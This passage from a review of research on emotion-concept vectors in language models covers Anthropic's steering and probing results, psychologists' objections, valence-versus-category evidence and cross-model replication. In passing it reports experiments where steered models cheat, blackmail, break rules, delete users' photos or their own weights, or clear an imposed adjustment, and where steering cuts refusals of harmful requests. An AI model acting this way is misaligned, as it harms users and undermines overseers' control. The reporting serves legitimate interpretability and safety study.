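A second Tylenol prompt shows where in the network this happens. The user feels great, is no longer in pain after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and wants help getting more. At the one digit that differs, Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear difference between the versions in the early layers. In later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for 8,000 mg, and the gap was largest just before the reply. The user is equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector can't simply be tracking the user's mood. The model must have combined the digit with the drug and the unit to arrive at something like an assessment of danger.

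Barenholtz acknowledges that averaged word embeddings can't explain this result. It is less clear that the result is about fear, because a vector for danger would behave the same way, and stories about frightened people usually involve danger.

The early and late layers also represent negation differently. The team compared users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they were not. At the emotion word, the early layers gave similar positive readings in both cases. By the late layers, the reading for "not feeling" the emotion had dropped to near zero, while the other stayed high. At the colon before the reply, the two readings differed only in later layers. Tigges and colleagues had found that negation reversed the sign of the sentiment reading in GPT-2 small. A drop to zero makes more sense for a named emotion, since someone who isn't angry need not feel the opposite of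 anger.

The team also tested whether the vectors had retained the plots of the stories. They added each of twelve vectors at half the length of a typical activation and asked the model "What just happened?" Evictions and pawn shops might have turned up in the answers if the "desperate" vector contained them, but the model kept replying that it had no context, occasionally in a different tone. When it had to complete "He feels", each vector made the matching emotion word more likely. The effect was less visible when the model described itself. For example, it wrote that it was "functioning properly right now" with the "angry" vector added.

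None of these tests shows whether the vectors respond to the assistant's own circumstances. To find out, the team searched transcripts from more than 6,000 evaluation scenarios and examined the fifty with the highest average reading for each vector. In one, a user asked about an attached contract, and the "surprised" reading jumped when the model noted in its reasoning that the file was missing. In a long coding session, the "desperate" reading rose when the model noted that it had already used 501,000 tokens. A person might well have reacted with surprise or desperation in these situations.

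These examples come from the top of a ranking, so they show that such responses occur, but not how common they are. In a similar search of transcripts from the model's training, the "panicked" vector responded when the model counted 21 customers in a document that listed 20. But most of the high readings in that search occurred because the task asked for emotional writing or the model was reading about something happy or distressing.

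### How the vectors are arranged

Among the 171 vectors, those for similar emotions point in similar directions. Fear is close to anxiety and sadness is close to grief, while joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity. This arrangement stays much the same from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

In a PCA of the whole set, the first component accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene and reflective emotions from angry and playful ones. For the 45 words with published human ratings, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with valence, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal. Among these words, valence ratings account for about two thirds of the variation in the first component, and arousal ratings for a little under half of the variation in the second.

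This roughly reproduces Russell's circle of emotions. But the two components leave 59% of the variance unexplained, so the vectors differ in many ways that the circle doesn't capture. The team also sorted the vectors into ten groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each point in the group whose average is nearest. Anger and fear are neighbours on Russell's circle but fell into different groups, so the vectors carry some information that separates emotions with similar valence and arousal.

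The groups don't match Ekman's basic emotions very well either. The words for three of his six, "afraid", "disgusted" and "surprised", all fall in one large group of 41 words that also includes "awestruck" and "embarrassed". This may be only weak evidence about the model, because the researchers chose the number of groups, and disgust might have separated from fear if they had chosen a larger number.

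Sofroniew and colleagues treat the geometry as a sanity check and do not find it "particularly surprising". They expect that a simple embedding model might produce a similar arrangement from the stories, or even from the emotion words alone. Hollowell's test with Gemma's token embeddings supports this expectation more for valence than for arousal. Sofroniew's team also asked Claude to rate the words for valence and arousal on a scale from 1 to 7. Its ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.92 for valence and 0.90 for arousal, more closely than either component did. Since a Claude model can state these ratings so accurately, it would be strange if nothing in its activations resembled them.

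### What Anthropic claims and does not claim

The team's central claim is that Sonnet 4.5 has representations of emotion concepts that generalize across contexts and influence its behaviour, including which tasks it prefers and how often it cheats or blackmails someone in tests. The team does not claim that the model feels anything or that emotion vectors are the only cause of these behaviours. It expects that the vectors still contain some accidental features of the stories.

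Emotions are also not special among the model's concepts. The same method should find vectors for hunger or physical soreness, and these might be just as strong. The team chose emotions because assistants constantly express enthusiasm or concern and rarely claim to be hungry. A model could therefore also have functional hunger, if a hunger vector made it behave like a hungry person. Some readers may find the term "functional emotions" less impressive than it sounds for this reason. But the possibility of functional hunger fits the argument from training, which applies to any human condition that helps predict what people write.

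The team lists several differences from human emotion. A language model has no heartbeat or hormones, and no circuitry that evolved to produce emotions. The same vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional characters. They mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas a person's sadness can last all day. The model learned its emotion concepts from language and culture, which the team finds somewhat reminiscent of Barrett's theory of constructed emotion.

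Despite these differences, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that people who refuse to use human vocabulary for models may fail to understand what the models do. On their account, calling a model "desperate" refers to a pattern that researchers can measure and that changes the model's behaviour. They suggest that the difference between representing an emotion and having one may not matter for understanding that behaviour. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, applies a stricter standard, requiring that an emotion also reorganize attention, decision speed and motivation.

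## The view that these are concepts of emotion and not emotional states

Goldenberg, a psychologist at Harvard, and James Gross, a psychologist at Stanford, argued in June 2026 that Anthropic had found concepts of emotions in Claude rather than emotions. Like Anthropic, they define emotions by their function, but they think Anthropic's definition leaves out most of that function. They don't object that Claude has no body or that it may feel nothing.

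In Goldenberg and Gross's account, an emotion involves interpreting a situation by marking what in it is relevant, threatening or otherwise significant, and it also reorganises how a person processes everything else. When someone becomes afraid, their attention narrows to the threat, they decide faster how to respond, they remember the frightening parts best, and they prepare to flee. Anger pushes people towards confrontation and makes them more sensitive to broken norms, while positive emotions widen the range of things they notice and think about. These changes last longer than a reflex and fade as the situation resolves. Goldenberg and Gross regard them as parts of the emotion, not as its consequences.

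Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Emotions both interpret situations and reorganise processing in response.
2. A system has functional emotions only if its internal states do both.
3. Claude's emotion vectors do some interpreting, but they change its output without reorganising attention, decision speed or motivation.
4. So Claude represents emotion concepts and does not have functional emotions.

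They grant that Claude evaluates context somewhat as people appraise situations, but add that a consistent vector for fear fits poorly with how much the brain activity behind human fear varies. Their main complaint is the lack of reorganisation. They call the evidence on it "mixed", but then state flatly that Claude's attention doesn't narrow and its decisions don't speed up. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly measured what Claude wrote and chose, so their results don't show whether either change happens.

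### Whether an emotion must reorganise processing

The disagreement is partly about how to define "functional emotions". Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits the definition that Sofroniew and colleagues give, but Goldenberg and Gross reply that this definition confuses the outputs of emotional processing with the process itself.

*Functional Emotion Without Character*, published in September, makes a similar criticism more precise. It borrows a test from the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, who hold that a genuine representation must play its characteristic role in producing a model's output. Steering shows that emotion vectors affect output, but this use is "role-neutral", since a vector for bread would also change what a model writes. To show that a fear vector plays the role of fear, researchers would need to find coordinated changes in appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act.

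That demand seems fair, but human emotions don't provide a very clear standard for it. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, cites research in which frightened people decide more cautiously and want more evidence before committing. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that fear speeds decisions. Fear could speed some decisions and slow others, since someone might jump away from a snake at once and then hesitate for a week over an investment. Similarly, *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) cites evidence that negative moods make people more analytical and positive moods more intuitive. Depending on the decision, then, a network that slowed down when its fear vector was active might be acting more like a frightened person.

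### What is fixed in a forward pass

Goldenberg and Gross base their claim about reorganisation on the architecture. A forward pass is one run through the layers to produce the next token, and they describe its structure as computationally fixed. This is true of the weights, the number of layers and the order of operations. It is not true of attention. At each layer, the share of attention that the current token i gives to an earlier token j is

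aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

The model computes the query qᵢ and the key kⱼ, each a list of d numbers, by multiplying the activations at positions i and j by fixed matrices. If we ignore the rescaling that most models do first, adding a fear vector v to the activation at position i changes the query by Wv, where W is the query matrix, and so changes the score for token j by (Wv) · kⱼ / √d. Attention then moves towards tokens whose keys match Wv, although no weight in the network has changed.

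Suppose a model is describing a kitchen and its attention is split equally among the words "knife", "kettle" and "calendar". If the fear vector raises the score for "knife" by 2, that word now gets about 79% of the attention and the other two get about 11% each. The entropy of the attention, a measure of how widely it is spread, falls from 1.10 to 0.67. This would be a literal narrowing of attention. Whether real fear vectors do this has to be tested. The model's fixed architecture doesn't settle the question, since a frightened person's brain also keeps the same basic structure.

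But this doesn't defeat the whole objection. Goldenberg and Gross also say that emotion vectors influence a model in the same way as any other feature of the context, and every word in a prompt alters attention somehow. A bread vector, for example, might pull attention towards a mention of a toaster. To answer them, researchers would have to find changes that are specific to fear, make sense as responses to danger, and occur together.

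A single forward pass may also be the wrong place to look for emotional states. *Functional Emotion Without Character* agrees that nothing within one pass amounts to emotional dynamics, and locates any such dynamics in the loop that feeds a model's outputs and their effects back into its input. A model that writes "this is getting dangerous" will have those words in its input at every later step. An assistant may run through this loop thousands of times in one task, giving its processing many chances to change.

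### What researchers could measure

#### Attention

In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) gave language models passages with different emotional tones, asked neutral factual questions about them, and measured how widely the models' attention spread. A classifier identified a passage's emotion from the attention pattern alone with 86% accuracy. Attention spread widely for anger and excitement and stayed local for sadness and disgust. Fear fell in between, so these results don't show the narrowing that Goldenberg and Gross describe.

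They don't count strongly against it either. The sad and angry passages were different texts, so they may have differed in sentence structure or subject as well as tone. A model can also read a frightening passage without being in anything like a state of fear. A better test would have the model read the same neutral text with and without a fear vector added, and would measure the entropy of its attention and the share going to possible threats. Vectors for anger and bread would serve as controls.

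*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) measured attention in Llama 3.2 3B as it replied to emotional messages. Words related to the user's emotion received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the rest of the message. But a word like "tornado" carries more information than "the" or "last", and a model may attend more to informative words whatever the subject, so the result may not reflect a bias towards emotional material like the one psychologists find in people. The paper cautions that attention shows where processing is allocated, not what caused the reply.

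#### Deliberation

A transformer normally does the same number of steps for every token, so fear can't make it produce a token faster. But reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and they can write more or less of it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict whether a model would call an external tool before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the model's activations along the direction for that decision, it reasoned for longer and in many cases changed its decision. The experiment didn't involve emotion, but it shows that changing a model's internal state can change how long it reasons.

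Some of Anthropic's transcripts suggest that emotion vectors might be involved in this too. Sofroniew and colleagues found high readings on the "unsettled", "paranoid" and "hysterical" vectors when the model kept rechecking its work. In one transcript, it wrote an "ABSOLUTELY FINAL ANSWER" of 22 words and then checked again. The vectors may only have been responding to the frantic wording. Researchers could test this by subtracting them and seeing whether the model stops checking sooner.

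#### Decisions

Zhou's main experiment comes closer to the kind of evidence Goldenberg and Gross want. In it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads images as well as text, judged from photographs whether buildings were safe after an earthquake. Without steering, the model called 27.0% of the unsafe buildings unsafe. Zhou made a fear vector from emotional scenes containing no damaged buildings, and adding it raised this figure to 75.7%. Happiness and random vectors of the same size had no significant effect.

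Zhou then separated the model's ability to tell the buildings apart from its willingness to declare one unsafe. If H is the share of unsafe buildings it flags and F is the share of other buildings it wrongly flags, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means that the model needs less evidence to declare a building unsafe. The fear vector lowered c by 1.515, but it also lowered d′ by 0.493. The reported scores imply that the steered model wrongly flagged about ten of the 28 other buildings, whereas it had flagged none before. It became more willing to see danger and somewhat worse at locating it.

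This resembles the way fear raises people's estimates of risk. Zhou's system first describes the damage and then makes a decision, and steering only the first stage reproduced 94.4% of the effect. The vector apparently altered how the model interpreted the photographs before it gave a verdict. This counts against the objection a sceptic could raise, that the vector merely made the word for "unsafe" more likely, which is the influence on output that Goldenberg and Gross already grant. However, the test covered only 65 buildings, and changing how a model interprets a scene is closer to the interpreting function of emotion than to the coordinated reorganisation that critics ask for.

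#### Memory and duration

Researchers have not come as close to testing memory. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which steered models produced an emotional memory and a classifier checked whether it matched the steered emotion. But the memories were hypothetical, so the test measured what the models invented. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) reports that emotion features active when a model first processes an event are absent when the model later recalls the event. This is also inconclusive, because a witness to a robbery may remember the gun unusually well without feeling frightened while describing it.

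To test biased memory directly, researchers could steer a model towards fear while it reads a long report, then remove the vector and ask for a summary. The model stores keys and values for each token as it reads, and steering would alter them. If the summary favoured threatening details over equally important neutral ones, fear would have affected what the model took from the text. Simple recall questions wouldn't work as well, because a model can often copy the answer from earlier in its context.

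Duration needs a separate test. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) offers one way to measure it, which is to add the probability that a model in a given condition stays in it on the next turn and the probability that a model outside the condition stays out. The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference, and it averaged 1.31 for hallucination, sycophancy and refusal. The same calculation could be tried on fear.

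### Collective fear

Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept emotions in a language model if its emotion representations produced sustained changes across several systems. To show that this doesn't require a biological body, they give the example of a group facing a common threat. The group's attention narrows to the danger, it makes decisions faster, and these changes persist while the threat lasts. They count this as genuine collective fear, even though no single body contains it.

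The example is an imperfect comparison with a language model because the members of a frightened crowd have bodies and are usually frightened themselves, so the crowd may get its emotional character from them. It shows that an emotion can be distributed, but it is weaker evidence that something could have an emotion when none of its parts do. Goldenberg and Gross don't really need the example to support that second claim, since they say that neither bodily arousal nor conscious feeling is necessary.

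The example also undermines their argument from the forward pass. A crowd can panic while the way people see, hear and shout to each other stays the same. Its fear shows up over many exchanges, and one shout would reveal very little of it. By the same reasoning, a model made of fixed forward passes could still go through something like an episode of fear over a long task.

### Whether the difference matters for behaviour

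Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that whether a model has an emotion or only represents one may not matter for predicting its behaviour. If steering with the "desperate" vector makes Claude more likely to blackmail someone, a developer has good reason to care about the vector, whether or not psychologists would call it an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues also question whether we should expect persistence from a transformer, since attention can retrieve the relevant emotion from earlier text when needed.

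But the two views lead to different predictions. An assistant might read a desperate email from a tenant facing eviction and then start an unrelated coding task. If the high "desperate" reading only represents the tenant's desperation, it should be little help in predicting how the assistant will write the code. If the assistant is in a state resembling desperation, it may be more likely to cheat. Sofroniew and colleagues propose watching for extreme readings while models are in use, and a monitor that couldn't distinguish these cases would raise many false alarms.

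Looking emotions up when they are needed isn't quite the same as having a lasting state, either. A model has a reason to retrieve a bear attack from earlier in the conversation when someone asks about bears, but not when someone asks it to proofread a letter. Psychologists call an emotion that carries over into an unrelated judgement "incidental", and such spillover would be good evidence for a state. But failing to find it wouldn't rule out a state. Zhou notes that a recent large experiment found no significant effect of incidental emotion on people's willingness to take risks, and nobody would conclude that the participants had only concepts of emotion.

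*Functional Emotion Without Character* argues that steering can work simply because a model uses human ideas about fear and shame to predict text. It proposes that evidence of an emotion belonging to the model itself would have to involve the model's own history and circumstances.

Claude's reaction to its shrinking token budget looks like a candidate for an emotional state. In an essay for The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust writes that the "desperate" vector prompted the model to work more efficiently, much as anxiety about an exam prompts a student to study. However, Sofroniew and colleagues only observed that the vector was highly active while the model was writing about its budget. The vector may have caused the model to resolve to be efficient, or the situation may have activated the vector and would have led to the same resolution without it. Subtracting the vector and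 checking whether the model still economises would help distinguish these possibilities.

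## The view that networks stably represent good and bad rather than particular emotions

A "fear" vector may mostly reflect that something bad is happening. On this view, networks reliably represent valence, but they represent the finer distinctions between fear, anger and sadness less reliably. Anthropic and its critics both assume instead that the vector has something to do with fear in particular.

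The view has a counterpart in psychology. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, borrow Russell's distinction between core affect and the named emotions that people construct from it. Someone who is tense and miserable before a medical appointment might call the feeling fear, but might call much the same state anger if the clinic has lost their records. Core affect includes arousal as well as how good or bad a person feels, so a network that stably represented only good and bad would represent half of it.

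### What would count against the view

Any emotion vector can be split into a part along the valence direction w, which has length 1, and a remainder r:

v = a w + r

Here a is positive for pleasant emotions and negative for unpleasant ones. The valence-first view requires the remainder r to be unreliable or to make little difference to what the model does, but r can be large. In Sonnet 4.5, the remainders must be large, because the component closest to valence accounted for only 26% of the variance among the 171 vectors.

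The clearest evidence against this view would be two emotions with the same valence but different effects. Suppose the vectors for fear and anger both have a valence component of −2. Adding either one pushes the model equally far towards "bad", so if fear makes it cautious and anger makes it rude, the difference must come from the rest of the vectors. Researchers often give their vectors the same overall length, but their valence components can still differ, so a weak effect from a fear vector might only mean that its valence component is smaller.

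### How much of the arrangement is valence

Sun and colleagues made vectors for 27 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B from labelled Reddit comments. The first principal component correlated with valence ratings at up to 0.89, while no single component correlated with arousal ratings above 0.54. Combining components by regression raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because a combination of several components can fit 27 points fairly well whatever the components represent.

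As a harder test, Sun and colleagues measured 44,728 English words that were not used to fit the two axes and compared the readings with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so the readings accounted for about half of the variation in valence ratings and about 5% in arousal ratings. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends more on context, which isolated words lack. Valence also dominates in other studies. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.90 between valence and the first component. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) recovers a valence axis from the averages for nine emotions without using any valence ratings.

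In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) asked models to name the emotion in Reddit comments and kept the comments that the models labelled correctly. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the activations apart and treated its accuracy as the distance between the two. The emotions formed a V, with neutral at the point and the pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Arousal rises with the strength of valence along both arms. The space curves only slightly, and Choi and Weber describe it as almost flat. Sun and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they steered Llama, whose text became more aroused whether they pushed it towards pleasant or unpleasant.

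Choi and Weber's other results give less support to valence. A first dimension stood out statistically in only 16 of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, and the variance was spread over about 17 dimensions, out of a maximum of 19 for 20 emotions. But their measure probably exaggerates the spread, because it treats classifier accuracy as the distance between emotions. Once the classifiers can separate nearly every pair, accuracy is close to 100% for all of them, so the emotions count as about equally far apart, and equally distant points fill as many dimensions as possible.

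They also steered Llama 3 70B along the direction between joy and anger, which shifted the valence of its sentences, though unevenly for the two emotions. The experiment can't distinguish a representation of valence from one of emotion categories, because joy and anger are both fairly high in arousal and differ mainly in how pleasant they are.

Arousal may be harder to find than valence, but it had more consistent effects on behaviour in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Steering Llama towards higher arousal at a strength of 0.30 lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 86.5% to 59.5%, and steering it towards lower arousal raised them. Random directions changed refusals by no more than 2 or 3 percentage points. By contrast, steering valence towards either pleasant or unpleasant made the model agree with the user less often in one opinion survey, which is odd if the vectors mainly control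 good versus bad.

Sun and colleagues suggest that steering may affect refusals simply by making the words typical of them more or less likely. In Llama, 77.1% of refusals start with "I can't", and the tokens typical of refusals lie towards the unpleasant, low-arousal end of the map. If so, the effect on refusals would still be evidence against the view that the model represents only valence, but it would be weaker evidence that arousal works in the model as it does in people.

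### What a reward does inside a model

The strongest support for valence comes from an experiment that had no emotional content. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to move through a maze made of emoji. Reaching a triangular ruler brought a reward, reaching a card index brought a punishment, and a receipt was neutral. The results held when the researchers swapped which emoji they rewarded, so they don't depend on the particular emoji.

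Han and colleagues averaged the activations for moves that led to each outcome. If μ₊, μ₋ and μ₀ are the averages for reward, punishment and neutral, the two vectors are

v₊ = μ₊ − ½(μ₋ + μ₀) and v₋ = μ₋ − ½(μ₊ + μ₀)

The vectors were nearly opposite. The subtraction itself produces some opposition, since three averages equally distant from one another would give a cosine similarity of −0.5. But the vectors were still opposed when the researchers subtracted only μ₀, which would have given +0.5 for equally distant averages.

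The axis between reward and punishment also closely matched the valence axis of emotion vectors (R² = 0.948, where 1 is a perfect fit). Steering towards punishment made the models describe themselves more negatively, express doubt about their answers, refuse more often and repeatedly backtrack in their reasoning. Steering towards reward had the opposite effects. On mathematics and general knowledge questions, the reward vector was more active when the model's answer was correct.

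This axis existed before the maze training. Vectors taken from the trained models had the same effects in models that had not been trained on the maze, and the effects also appeared in base models. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "recruited" a direction that already existed. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up that found the axis was small but reliable before reinforcement learning amplified it.

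Han and colleagues say the axis represents what they call functional welfare, an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the system relative to its goals. This isn't quite the same as the valence of a text, since a model that writes a good elegy is succeeding with sad material. The close fit suggests that models use much the same direction for both, and that valence may therefore be more than a summary of how emotion words differ.

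The maze experiment is weaker evidence that networks lack stable representations of particular emotions. Its maze offered only reward and punishment, which can produce only one contrast, so the experiment could not have detected fear or anger. A maze where some tiles signaled a later loss and others took away points already won might lead a model to represent fear and sadness differently.

The same ambiguity arises with natural setbacks. When Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, without steering it, several indicators of frustration rose and the model became more likely to break rules. A person in that position might well be frustrated, but they might also be ashamed or anxious, and all three would score low on a single scale of how well things are going.

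### Choosing by hidden valence

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether valence affects choices even when the model can't read it in the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 56 short first-person passages for each of four pleasant states (contentment, flow, relief and serenity) and four unpleasant ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). The researchers subtracted the average activation for the unpleasant passages from the average for the pleasant ones, and removed the ten directions along which 96 neutral passages varied most. They injected the resulting vector at the middle layer of each model.

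In the experiment, the model "visits" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and describes its experience there. It then chooses which to continue in. In the simplest version, Berg and Kaiser steered the model while it wrote about one of the zones and turned the steering off before it chose. More positive steering made the model more likely to choose that zone, but it also made the descriptions more cheerful, so the model may have based its choice only on what it had written.

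So they had the model write all the descriptions without steering and then process the same words again, this time with the vector added during the passages about one zone. The words were identical in every condition. All that differed was the stored keys and values. If p_S and p_U are the probabilities of choosing the steered and unsteered zones, the preference is

m = log p_S − log p_U

and the effect of the hidden valence is m with steering minus m without it. In OLMo 2 32B, an open model, this effect rose steadily with the steering dose.

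The effect was robust in five of the seven models, all except Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. When the researchers combined this question with one about which zone to avoid, the valence vector in all seven models had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random directions, although in Qwen3 32B this result came entirely from the avoidance question. In the five models with the robust effect, vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow had smaller effects than the valence vector.

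OLMo's developers have released versions from several stages of its training, so Berg and Kaiser could see when the behaviour appeared. The valence vector, which represents good and bad, was nearly the same at every stage, but it had little effect on the base model's choices. That effect emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage of post-training in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers.

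OLMo also seemed to avoid the negative vector when it could. Berg and Kaiser gave it a tool that would clear an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. OLMo used the tool on about 35% of turns under full-strength negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% under random directions.

It is less clear whose good or bad the networks represent. Berg and Kaiser steered three models during passages that described visits by someone called Maya. This changed each model's own choice about as much as steering during passages about its own visits, with the ratio of the two effects between 0.99 and 1.08. The models apparently associated valence with the place, regardless of who visited it.

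These results show that a general vector for good and bad can guide choices. Because the researchers pooled serenity with flow and dread with weariness, the results don't show whether each state would have worked equally well. Even if dread alone made a model avoid a zone and weariness alone made it indifferent, the pooled average could still have produced a steady preference.

### Emotions that are equally bad but differ

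Researchers who think the categories are real can point to how well the vectors pick out one emotion from all the rest. This is a harder test than separating pairs, since two emotions at different points on a single scale from bad to good are also easy to tell apart. A vector that only measured badness could isolate the worst emotion but would do poorly on those in the middle. Khan and colleagues' cleaned vectors did well on this test for eight emotions, which would be difficult if the vectors differed mainly in valence.

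The behavioural evidence is more direct. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "desperate" vector made blackmail more likely, while the "happy" and "sad" vectors both made it less likely. Desperation and sadness had opposite effects even though both are unpleasant. A defender of core affect could answer that desperation is more activated than sadness, so valence and activation together might explain the result even if valence alone does not.

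In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) describe a test whose results are harder to explain as a representation of good and bad. They made a vector for pain, including humiliation and grief, in 25 open models. They then compared painful sentences with sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless sensations and neutral facts. The vector separated pain from these controls with scores between 0.93 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. These scores alone are weak evidence, since static word embeddings scored 0.84 to 0.88.

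But on average, the pain vector's reading was higher when a user insulted the model or rejected its work than when the user was suffering, and the reverse was true of the fear vector. If both vectors mainly measured badness, they should have ranked these conversations the same way. Static embeddings didn't reproduce the pain vector's gap between the two kinds of conversation.

The measured similarity between the pain and fear vectors depends heavily on the baseline. Tagliabue and colleagues' usual method subtracts the average of the controls, which include fear, from pain, and it gave a cosine similarity of 0.12. When they used neutral sentences as the baseline for both, the similarity was 0.58, and the similarity between pain and other negative emotions was 0.77. The pain and fear vectors evidently share a large component, much as the valence-first view predicts.

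The researchers then steered a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B with vectors of equal length while it chose between two buttons. The table gives the share of trials in which it chose the first option.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
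| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Agree with a false claim, or correct it | 0% | 11% | 15% | 13% | 3% |

The pain vector had already lost most of what it shares with fear, yet it had by far the largest effect on the destructive choices. The fear vector, measured from neutral sentences, still contained the general badness but had no more effect than a random direction. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if valence caused the effect and the rest of each vector were noise. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* reports a similar difference in the text models write. At the highest dose, its pain direction produced words like "worthless" or "ashamed" in all ten completions and its sadness direction in six, while fear produced them in at most one.

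The button results don't show that the model wanted to do harm. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked the steered model which button was better and which was worse, it gave the harmful button as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. The effect also held only within a narrow range of doses. The unsteered model never pressed the button that deleted the photos in 560 choices following conversations in which users mistreated it.

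Some negative vectors are easier to distinguish than others. Across a set of ten choices, the effects of sadness resembled a weaker version of those of pain, differing by about 8 percentage points after rescaling, while the effects of fear differed from those of pain by 33. The lamp comparisons do distinguish sadness from pain, but fear provides the strongest evidence that this model has more than one way of representing "bad".

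## Whether the same emotion vectors recur across texts, media and models

The pain, fear and sadness vectors that pushed a Qwen model towards different buttons all came from one model and one set of sentences. Other sentences or another model might have produced different vectors. Researchers can test this in three ways. They can check whether two vectors for fear point the same way, which makes sense only within one model or after aligning the coordinates of two. They can compare how a whole set of emotions is arranged, which works for any pair of models. Or they can add a vector from one source in a different setting and see whether it has the same effect. Across sources, the arrangement of emotions matches much better than the directions of individual vectors. The evidence on effects is recent and mostly limited to six emotions.

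### From Claude to another large model

Hollowell's study is the closest replication of Anthropic's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories from the published prompts, and Hollowell ran the stories through Gemma 2 27B, a base model from a different company. Hollowell kept every choice that Anthropic had disclosed, without adjusting any to make the two models agree. The table's last column gives the results for Gemma's static embeddings, before any layer has run.

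| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 31 | Gemma's static embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on first component | 26% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Variance on second component | 15% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| First component and valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Second component and arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Claude and Gemma match closely. The human ratings Anthropic used cover only 45 of the words, so the 95% interval for Gemma's valence correlation is wide (0.54 to 0.85), and it includes Claude's value.

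Hollowell still doesn't count arousal as replicated. It correlates with the second component only when all 171 words are included, which explains why Sun and colleagues found no arousal component among 27 emotions. The correlation is also reliable only in the later layers. With the sign convention held fixed, it was −0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and it stayed positive from layer 27 onward. Valence was much steadier, rising from around 0.5 in the early layers to about 0.74 in layers 27 to 34.

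The earlier layers also contained information about arousal, but it was spread over two components. At layer 26, the second and third components together gave a correlation of 0.71 with arousal.

Hollowell also sorted the vectors into ten groups, as Anthropic had. The sorting algorithm, k-means, starts from random positions and can give different groups each time, so Hollowell ran it 50 times and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that match only by chance. The runs scored 0.686 on average against one another and 0.660 against Anthropic's published groups, so Gemma's groupings resembled Claude's almost as much as they resembled each other across runs. The groups for joy, anger and fear recurred most consistently, while words like "infatuated" and "bored" changed groups between runs.

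These results are less impressive given the figures in the embedding column. In the static embeddings, the arrangement of the 171 emotions already had a similarity of 0.882 to the arrangement at layer 31, and the average over the first twelve layers was almost the same, at 0.887. Two models with sensible word embeddings might therefore agree on most of the arrangement before either had processed a sentence. Arousal is the part that clearly develops in the network's later layers, but it also depends most on how it is measured, which is a slight problem for the replication.

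About half of Gemma's vectors peaked on numerals, punctuation and the like, compared with two thirds of random directions, so a familiar arrangement does not make each vector a good detector. Many of the numerals came from a chat collection that replaces people's names with tags such as "NAME_1". 36 vectors peaked on the digit in such a tag, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed". Hollowell notes that these 36 emotions, which include embarrassment and gratitude, all concern how people see or relate to one another. But eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same digit in the same document, so the geometric difference between "jubilant" and "delighted" did not affect where they peaked.

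In Hollowell's other check on ordinary text, pairs of vectors with a high cosine similarity tended to be active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.907 across all 14,535 pairs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors that point in nearly the same direction must give similar readings on any text, which accounts for some of the correlation.

### Small models from several developers

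Jeong compared five small models and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between their arrangements of emotion vectors. All five read the same passages, which covered only 21 emotion categories, including neutral. The most similar pair was Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, two generations from the same developer. Arrangements also seem to recur across model sizes. Choi and Weber found the same V-shaped layout in Llama 3 70B as in models with 7 and 9 billion parameters.

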